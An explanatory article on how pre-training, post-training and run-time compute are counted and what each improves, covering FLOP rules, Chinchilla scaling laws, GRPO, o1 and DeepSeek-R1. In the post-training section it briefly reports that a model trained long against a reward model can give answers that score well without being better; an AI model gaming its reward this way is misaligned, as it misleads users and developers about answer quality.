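# Pre-training, post-training and run-time compute: what each improves and how they trade off

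## What are the three kinds of compute, and how is each counted?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text until the answer is complete. Building and running a model takes a great deal of arithmetic, called compute, at three stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, mostly on chosen examples and on the model's own scored attempts at tasks. Run-time compute, also called inference or test-time compute, is what the trained model uses each time someone asks it a question.

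Tokens are pieces of text, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a web collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

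Pre-training has its own yardstick, the loss. Take a text that the model has never seen, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%; at a loss of 1.9, it gives about 15%. Reductions that look tiny can take a lot of compute.

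### A model's life in order

Few developers publish the whole training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for the Olmo 3 models, which were built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text fluently but has had little training in answering requests.

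The next stage, mid-training, used 100 billion tokens of denser material: mathematics, code, questions with answers, instructions, and worked-out reasoning. Training on another 100 billion tokens of long documents then increased the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

The team began post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples of the wanted output. They then trained the model briefly on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, the attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The reward is verifiable if a program can assign the score, for example by running software tests or checking the final answer.

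All this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, with 47 days for everything through the long-document stage and 9 for post-training. The team later continued its best RL run for 21 more days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

After that, people use the model. Its parameters stay fixed, but the amount it generates before giving an answer can still vary.

### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

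A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one number and the product is added to a running sum, making one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Running a trained model requires only this forward pass, so reading a token of a question and writing a token of an answer each take about 2N FLOP.

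Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the right token more probable. For every matrix multiplication on the way forward there are two on the way back: one carries the error signal to the layer below, the other yields the adjustments to the parameters. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N. Together the passes cost 6N per token, and training on D tokens costs

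C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in 2020, and most of the field has used it since. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, compared the rule with a full count of operations.

The definition of N varies somewhat. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla team counted all parameters. The difference is small for large models. Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger adjustment. They send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, and N counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, needs as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion, but its owner still needs enough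 memory to hold all trillion.

RL uses both rules because the model first generates each rollout token, at 2N, and then learns from it, at 6N, for 8N in total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds another 2N when the method also runs the tokens through a frozen reference copy of the model, bringing the total to 10N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8N and also counts the question's tokens, since the model must process them even when it doesn't learn from them.

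Now take a model of 100 billion parameters and price its whole life.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | 6N | 6 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 billion | 6N | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 billion | 8N | 5 × 10²² | 0.9% |
| One long answer | 10,000 | 2N | 2 × 10¹⁵ | one part in 3 billion |

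The RL row is based on 100,000 problems, with 64 rollouts per problem and 10,000 tokens per rollout. RL's share of under 1% depends on these assumptions. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the same run would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as pre-training. A later section covers how far companies have scaled RL.

### What the rules leave out

The 2N rule ignores attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, and the cost of attention grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give the missing term as 2 × layers × text length × width, where width is the number of values that the model carries for each token. Since N is roughly 12 × layers × width², the missing part amounts to

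text length / (12 × width)

of the 2N that the rule does count. Suppose the example model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which comes to about 100 billion parameters. At 10,000 tokens attention adds 8%. At about 123,000 tokens it doubles the bill, and at a million it would be eight times everything else. Developers have ways to hold this down: in Olmo 3, three layers out of every four look back only 4,096 tokens.

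*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training a model of 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) when the text came in stretches of 512 tokens, and 83.4 when it came in stretches of 32,000. The 6ND formula gives the same amount of compute for both runs.

FLOP counts also omit idle hardware, which matters more for RL. They measure the arithmetic a job requires, but chips never run at their full rated speed. Pre-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model ran at about 41% of that speed. At the same efficiency, pre-training the example model would take about four million GPU-hours on chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

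RL does much less arithmetic per GPU-hour than pre-training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that RL for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 9% of the 1.05 million used for pre-training. Applying the 8N and 6N rules to the token counts for the same two stages gives a share of about 0.5%. (The RL count covers only the tokens that the model learned from, so including any discarded rollouts would narrow the gap a little.) In pre-training the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. A rollout has to be generated one token at a time, and the chips that did the learning sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. If the same twentyfold discrepancy held for the example model, its RL run, at 0.9% of pre-training in arithmetic, would take roughly a sixth as much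 chip time as pre-training. A quoted share for RL is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies arithmetic or chip time.

Both rules also count only a single successful run. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues logged, 82% went on experiments, failed runs and tuning. Published totals do not always cover the same stages either, so a chart of "training compute" can easily compare unlike things. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, includes pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and training on another model's outputs in its total but excludes RL, and warns that its figures for rival models cover a different mix of stages.

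### Paying once and paying every time

A long answer from the example model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so three billion of them use as much compute as pre-training did. A service that handles 300 million questions a day that need long answers reaches that total in ten days.

The developer trains a model once, and everyone who uses it shares the result. Spread over three billion long answers, pre-training adds 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to each, which is as much as generating the answer itself takes. Spread over 300 billion answers, it adds 1%. Run-time compute can't be shared this way. If the developer improves answers by making each one ten times longer, each takes at least ten times as much compute for as long as the model stays in service. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on the subject, compared the two to a stock and a flow in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He also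 compared pre-training to giving an employee more years of schooling, and run-time compute to giving them more hours on the assignment.

Training and run-time compute are not fully separate, because N appears in both formulas. Making a model bigger raises the compute needed to train it and also the run-time compute for every token, which is 2N. This is one reason to train a small model for longer than would make sense if only training compute mattered.

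"Run-time compute" can mean two quantities that people often confuse. One is the compute used to produce a single answer. It can rise because the model writes a longer chain of reasoning or makes many separate attempts, and it affects how good the answer is. The other is the total compute a company uses to serve its users, which is the compute per answer multiplied by the number of answers. This total can grow tenfold because ten times as many people have signed up, without any answer getting better. So a company can spend more on inference than on training even if its models use little compute on each answer.

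Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, distinguish the two. They point out that earlier work on inference compute had considered only the total volume of single answers. They count k attempts at the same problem, which take 2Nk FLOP per token served for a model with N parameters. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token therefore allows one attempt from a model with 70 billion parameters, or ten from a model with 7 billion.

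### Cases that blur the lines

Rollouts are the clearest case, because the model generates text just as it does for a customer, but during training. Morrison and colleagues call the part of their system that generated the rollouts "functionally identical" to a large public deployment. By the 8N rule, generating rollouts accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in RL, but in the Olmo 3 run it took 71% of the GPU-hours. It still makes sense to count rollouts as post-training, since the developer pays for them once and what the model learns from them stays in its parameters.

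Synthetic data is harder to classify. Developers now have existing models write much of the material for fine-tuning, which uses run-time compute before the training run begins. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer to generate data and filter out problems that were too easy. All the final training runs together took 1.5 million. The supercomputer's chips are older and slower, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the first is clearly not negligible, and 6ND includes none of it. When the data comes from another company's model, the compute is counted in that company's total, if it is counted at all.

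Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and offers a working definition of a phase that is shorter than pre-training, longer than fine-tuning, and mixes specialised and instruction-style text with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) likewise places its compute needs between those of pre-training and post-training. It uses the same method as pre-training, since the model still predicts the next token, at 6N FLOPs per token. Its data can look a lot like post-training data, and the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of the base model. That is a reasonable convention, but a "base model" from 2025 or 2026 has often been trained on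 a fair amount of material that used to appear only in post-training, which complicates any experiment that compares models before and after RL.

### One attempt or many

Loss describes a base model well and says little about whether a finished one can solve a problem. For that, researchers mostly use pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

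pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 5% and k = 20, this gives 64%, so a model that fails a problem 95% of the time will more often than not solve it at least once in 20 tries.

The formula applies to a single problem, but a benchmark score is an average over many. Roberts and colleagues point out that applying the formula to the average p gives too high a number. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and never solves another. The average p is again 5%, but pass@20 is 88% on the first problem and zero on the second, where extra attempts don't help because p is zero. The overall pass@20 is therefore 44%.

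Pass@k also counts a success when one of the k attempts is right, even if no one could tell which one. This hardly matters when a program can check the answer, but it matters a great deal for a legal memo or a research plan. Twenty attempts also still use twenty times as much compute as one.

### How one scaling law became three

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Until 2024, the phrase nearly always referred to pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues had found that pre-training loss fell smoothly as compute increased, and that some trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

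OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. Two charts in the post plotted o1's score on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. The score rose with the amount of RL in one chart and with the time the model spent thinking in the other. OpenAI published no formula, but it said that the limits on this kind of scaling differ substantially from those on pre-training.

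The timing was good for NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips involved. On an earnings call that November, when there were worries that progress in pre-training was slowing, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that pre-training scaling was intact. According to Computer Weekly, he conceded that it was "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical law". He also pointed to post-training and inference as further places to scale, according to PYMNTS's *After Posting 94% Revenue Jump, Nvidia CEO Says Company Has Room*. By January, NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) included a slide titled "From one to three scaling laws".

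NVIDIA's Kari Briski then wrote of "three distinct laws", for pre-training, post-training and test-time compute, in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*. Briski wrote that post-training could take around 30 times as much compute as pre-training, but that figure covers all the derivative models that other organisations might build from one original, rather than a single model. NVIDIA has since extended the series to AI agents.

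The slogan accurately lists the places to spend compute, but the evidence didn't yet support its claim about scaling laws. Nine months after the slide, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) still found that RL had no predictive methods comparable to those for pre-training, and reported experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours that aimed to develop some.

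## What does more pre-training compute improve?

More pre-training compute makes a model better at predicting text, which requires many other abilities. A model needs grammar to predict "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", a fact to complete "The capital of Mongolia is", and multiplication to complete "17 × 24 =". To continue a half-written computer program, it needs to keep track of which variables exist. The text itself supplies the answer to each prediction, so nobody has to label the examples, and they all adjust the same parameters.

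A good predictor is also a good compressor. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so lower loss means a smaller file. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as mostly the product of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression helps explain why models learn rules as well as phrases. A training set contains far more text than the parameters can hold word for word. A working method of multiplication lowers the loss more for the space it takes up than a memorised answer does, because it helps with every multiplication problem instead of just one. But the model can also learn an unsound shortcut, since one that is right most of the time lowers the loss too.

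Ordinary text mixes all these demands, so a better predictor tends to be somewhat better at nearly everything. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compared Chinchilla on 19 kinds of text with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute less effectively. Chinchilla needed fewer bits to encode all 19. The reduction was about 3% on medical abstracts and mathematics exercises, 11% on program code, and 16%, the largest, on old books from Project Gutenberg, though some of those books may have been in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2020. Their models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, so performance on both improved together.

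### Kaplan's laws and the Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell with parameters N as N^−0.076 when only model size limited it, with training tokens D as D^−0.095 when only the amount of text did, and with compute C as C^−0.050 when compute was the limit and the team allocated it well. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by 11%. At a fixed number of parameters, the network's ratio of width to depth could vary fortyfold with little effect on the loss.

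The resulting advice was to spend extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Much of the field did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

DeepMind's researchers checked the advice with more than 400 training runs, on models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed, and plotted the final loss against size. Small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones because they had seen too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets and found that model size and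 the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

They then tested this result by training a full-scale model, Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, with a lead of more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

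Researchers took longer to work out why the two teams disagreed. The DeepMind team blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) instead traced the gap to how each team counted the arithmetic in the last layer, how long the learning rate took to warm up, and how carefully they tuned the training settings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* simulated 20 small models with the DeepMind team's formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan's team had, and found a growth rate close to Kaplan's. The original advice was therefore roughly right for tiny models counted the way Kaplan's team counted them, but it was wrong when developers applied it to models a hundred times larger.

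### What ten times the compute buys

The Chinchilla team summed up their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. No amount of training can reveal which name a novelist will give the next character. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself they give

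1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the compute, split evenly, N and D each grow 3.16-fold:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

Those constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had used 20 for Chinchilla and its other two methods supported that choice. It also came with error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the lead authors confirmed the cause: the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants for print made things worse. The corrected formula is

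L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which puts Chinchilla at 1.97 and a model with ten times the compute at 1.92. The best ratio comes out at about 20.

With either set of constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 to 0.07. But most of the loss is a floor that more compute can't remove. Ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above that floor with the original constants and 34% with the corrected ones.

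The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model has become better at predicting. Many tokens, such as the second half of a common word, are easy for any decent model. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on some skill, and the model goes from giving the right token a 10% chance to giving it 90%. The model would have gone from mostly lacking the skill to mostly having it, but the average loss would fall by just 0.022. The whole fall from 1.94 to 1.86 equals such a change on about one token in thirty.

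The formula predicts a loss of about 2.0 for Gopher with either set of constants, and a loss 0.03 to 0.06 lower for Chinchilla. That small difference accompanied Chinchilla's 7-point lead on MMLU.

### From loss to test scores

Accuracy on a task usually follows the loss along an S-shaped curve. Roberts and colleagues write it in this form:

accuracy = ceiling / (1 + exp(s × (L − m)))

Here m is the loss at the middle of the curve, and s sets how steep the curve is. While the loss is well above m, better prediction barely raises the score. Near m the score climbs quickly, and below m the curve flattens as the model approaches the ceiling. Strictly, L is the loss on the task's correct answers, which generally falls along with the loss on ordinary text.

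The table applies the curve to two imaginary tasks, using the original Chinchilla constants for the loss. Both have a ceiling of 100% and s = 30. The easier one has its midpoint at a loss of 1.90 and the harder one at 1.80.

| Compute | Predicted loss | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 25% | 2% |
| 10 times | 1.86 | 74% | 13% |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 93% | 40% |
| 1,000 times | 1.78 | 98% | 66% |

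The loss fell smoothly throughout, but testing only the first model on the harder task would suggest that it lacked the ability, and testing only the last two on the easier task would suggest that scaling had nearly stopped working.

Models learn to complete tasks with many steps late in scaling, and the improvement can look sudden even when they get steadily better at each step. If an answer requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds on 35%, and at 95% on 60%.

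To isolate the effect of pre-training, Roberts and colleagues used 106 models that differed only in size, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and in the amount of training text, from 50 million to 120 billion tokens of the same web collection. They tested the models on eight tasks, including science questions, arithmetic, recall of simple facts, and spatial reasoning. By combining a formula for the loss with an S-shaped curve, they predicted accuracy well enough to identify better combinations of size and text, which they confirmed by training new models. The tasks had to be easy because every model had fewer than a billion parameters.

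Evidence from large models is less clear. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, plots released models' benchmark scores against their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the gain was around 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. The models also differed in age, data and post-training, so these gains can't be attributed to pre-training compute alone.

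Although the curve is easy to fit afterwards, it is hard to use for prediction because m is unknown until some model gets near it. In the examples from OpenAI's post, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, GPT-4 could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. This is compatible with Pachocki's point, since a forecast of general strength need not show which particular skills will come with it.

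### Which skills follow the loss

Some skills, such as recalling rare facts, should follow the loss closely because they are so near to the training task. A model can't work out the birthplace of an obscure botanist by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, and more parameters and more text both help with that. Each such fact affects very few tokens, so a model can keep learning rare facts while its average loss hardly changes.

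More pre-training compute also improves a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Web pages contain many glossaries, tables and lists of questions with answers, and a model can predict the next entry by working out the pattern from the earlier ones. It does the same task when a user gives it three worked examples and a fourth question. According to OpenAI, this ability arrived with GPT-3.

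More pre-training probably also improves a model's grasp of different languages, since each has its own vocabulary and grammar to learn. Chinchilla needed about 11% fewer bits than Gopher to encode the multilingual records of the European Parliament, compared with 3.5% fewer for general web text. This is weak evidence, because the records are a single collection of rather formal text.

Other skills depend heavily on what happens after pre-training. A base model may have learned everything it needs to answer a question, yet follow the question with five more, as a web page might. Long reasoning is the biggest exception to the link between pre-training loss and ability. Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its pre-training loss.

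In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov measured how loosely loss tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among reasoning models with public parameters, the index rose over time even when the base model's loss stayed the same, at about 52% of the rate for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture. Loss therefore shows fairly well how much a model gained from pre-training, but it is a poor guide to the finished model's score.

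### Where the returns run out

The formula predicts diminishing returns. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, the first tenfold increase lowers the predicted loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051 and the third by 0.036. With the original constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times as much compute.

Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, which leaves either 0.25 or 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss for later models to remove. The floor also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Code is more predictable than prose, so OpenAI's reported losses below 0.8 on code don't contradict these estimates. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with each small reduction representing a larger gain in ability. This is plausible, because the remaining improvements would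 be on the tokens that are hardest to predict, but it is a conjecture.

Long extrapolations are even less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training run in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold. This is a reason to treat the bottom rows of the table above with caution.

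Text may run short before compute does. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text has to grow in proportion to the square root of compute. The DeepMind team estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 292 trillion. *Scaling Laws*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, cites a projection that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would use about 800 trillion tokens, roughly 150 times as many as Olmo 3's main pre-training stage. Developers need even more text per parameter when they train a small model for longer than is compute-optimal so that it will be cheaper to run.

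Repeating text helps for a while. Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, because Wikipedia is good but small, and covered only 13% of the available code. According to the lecture notes, Muennighoff and colleagues found that once a developer has used all the new text, the benefit of each further pass declines predictably, and extra compute is eventually better used for adding parameters than for more repetition.

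### Better data and better algorithms

All these limits assume a fixed method, but researchers can also change the constants by improving the method. For a Chinchilla-sized model, a technique that shrank both A and B enough to cut the loss above the floor by 29% would lower the loss as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Researchers describe such gains as effective compute, the amount an older method would have needed for the same result. Raising the exponents a and b would be better still, since the advantage would grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements do behave this way, with little or no benefit in small experiments and a large one in big runs. Small experiments can therefore miss some of the most valuable ideas.

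The quality of the training text also matters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, which eases the data shortage somewhat. In Denain's 2025 comparison, newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outscored older ones that had used the same amount of training compute. Part of that lead may come from better post-training rather than better pre-training.

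In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under a fixed scaling law, the improvements should have become smaller and smaller. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute. It published the losses without the compute behind each model, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. The acceleration followed widespread claims at the end of 2024 that pre-training had hit a wall. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said then that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", and press reports soon afterwards described GPT-4.5 as only a moderate improvement on GPT-4 despite a huge increase in cost.

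## What does more post-training compute improve?

Pre-training makes a model somewhat better at nearly everything, while post-training mostly improves whatever the developer demonstrates or rewards. The gains from more post-training compute therefore depend on the method.

### What each method teaches

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict chosen answers token by token. It quickly teaches a format, a tone or a narrow skill, such as writing database queries to a company's conventions. Yann Dubois, who co-leads one of OpenAI's post-training teams, recalls in the 2026 interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot, needed only about 50,000 examples. Larger sets eventually stop helping. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the reasoning model of the same name, states that about a million worked solutions were enough for a freshly fine-tuned model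 to match the model that wrote them. Much larger sets added little and risked narrowing the model's range of answers, which leaves less variety for later RL to learn from.

Dubois calls fine-tuning "behavior cloning" and says that a model can't surpass the people it copies. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make up facts, if the examples it copies state facts it never learned. RL can penalise made-up facts because it scores the model's own output.

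Many everyday requests have no single right answer. For these, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward. More training of this kind makes a model more helpful, more polite and better at following instructions, and also shapes what it refuses to do. Microsoft's team trained helpfulness and safety together, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. But the reward model only estimates what people like, so after a long run the model being trained can give answers that score well without being better.

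RL with verifiable rewards suits mathematics, code and long tasks with tools, where a program can check the result. To build software tasks, Microsoft AI started from 102 million code changes proposed on GitHub. It kept about 4.87 million that met its conditions, including a link to a reported problem, and had an AI agent try to build a working copy of the software for each. A usable task needs at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns, and earns its reward by making the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

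### One update, step by step

A common RL method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the expected score of an attempt. GRPO saves the compute needed for that second model. It has the original model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

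Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Every rollout then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

This comes to +1.73 for the two successes and −0.58 for the six failures. For every token in the successful rollouts, the training program calculates how to change the parameters to make that token more probable, and weights the change by 1.73. It makes the tokens in the failed rollouts less probable, with a weight of 0.58. A limit keeps a single update from changing the model too much. In Microsoft's version, the training objective initially gave no further credit for raising a token's probability beyond 2.5 times its old value. The model then makes new attempts with the adjusted parameters.

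GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a mistake in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training discourages mistakes only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in failed attempts. GRPO still raised the MATH benchmark score of DeepSeek's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7%.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rollouts, even though generating them used compute. This happens often when problems are too hard or too easy. With 16 attempts at a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, all 16 fail in 98.4% of groups. At a 99% success rate, all 16 succeed in 85% of groups. At 50%, only about one group in 33,000 has identical rewards.

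Developers therefore filter their problems. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups of answers that include at least one right and one wrong. Microsoft's team generated 16 rollouts per problem and continued to the full 128 only if 5% to 80% of the first 16 succeeded.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 made this kind of training famous. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, it solved 74% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, the company's general chat model at the time. The gains varied by subject and task. In OpenAI's results on GPQA Diamond, o1 led GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, almost 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. On MMLU, which includes many factual questions, it led by only 3 points, though GPT-4o already scored 88%. Human judges preferred an early version of o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but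 not for some writing tasks. This pattern fits what the training rewarded, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL because o1 also did much more reasoning before it answered.

OpenAI's chart of o1's training shows that each tenfold increase in compute raised the model's AIME score by about the same number of points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the axis shows only RL compute, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 from partly pre-trained models.

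DeepSeek published a working method four months later. It trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO without fine-tuning first, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the answers grew longer during training and that the model began to revisit its earlier steps, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek had not directly rewarded longer answers or revisiting steps.

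R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning and a reward for sticking to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 39.2% for V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. R1 scored 65.9% against V3's 36.2% on a set of recent programming problems, and 71.5% against 59.1% on GPQA Diamond. The RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts at 3.75% of pre-training compute.

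### The S-shaped law

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for a scaling law for RL. Most of their experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each problem. They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, tested it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and finally ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

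The average pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, which is one reason this shape fits better than the power laws used for pre-training.

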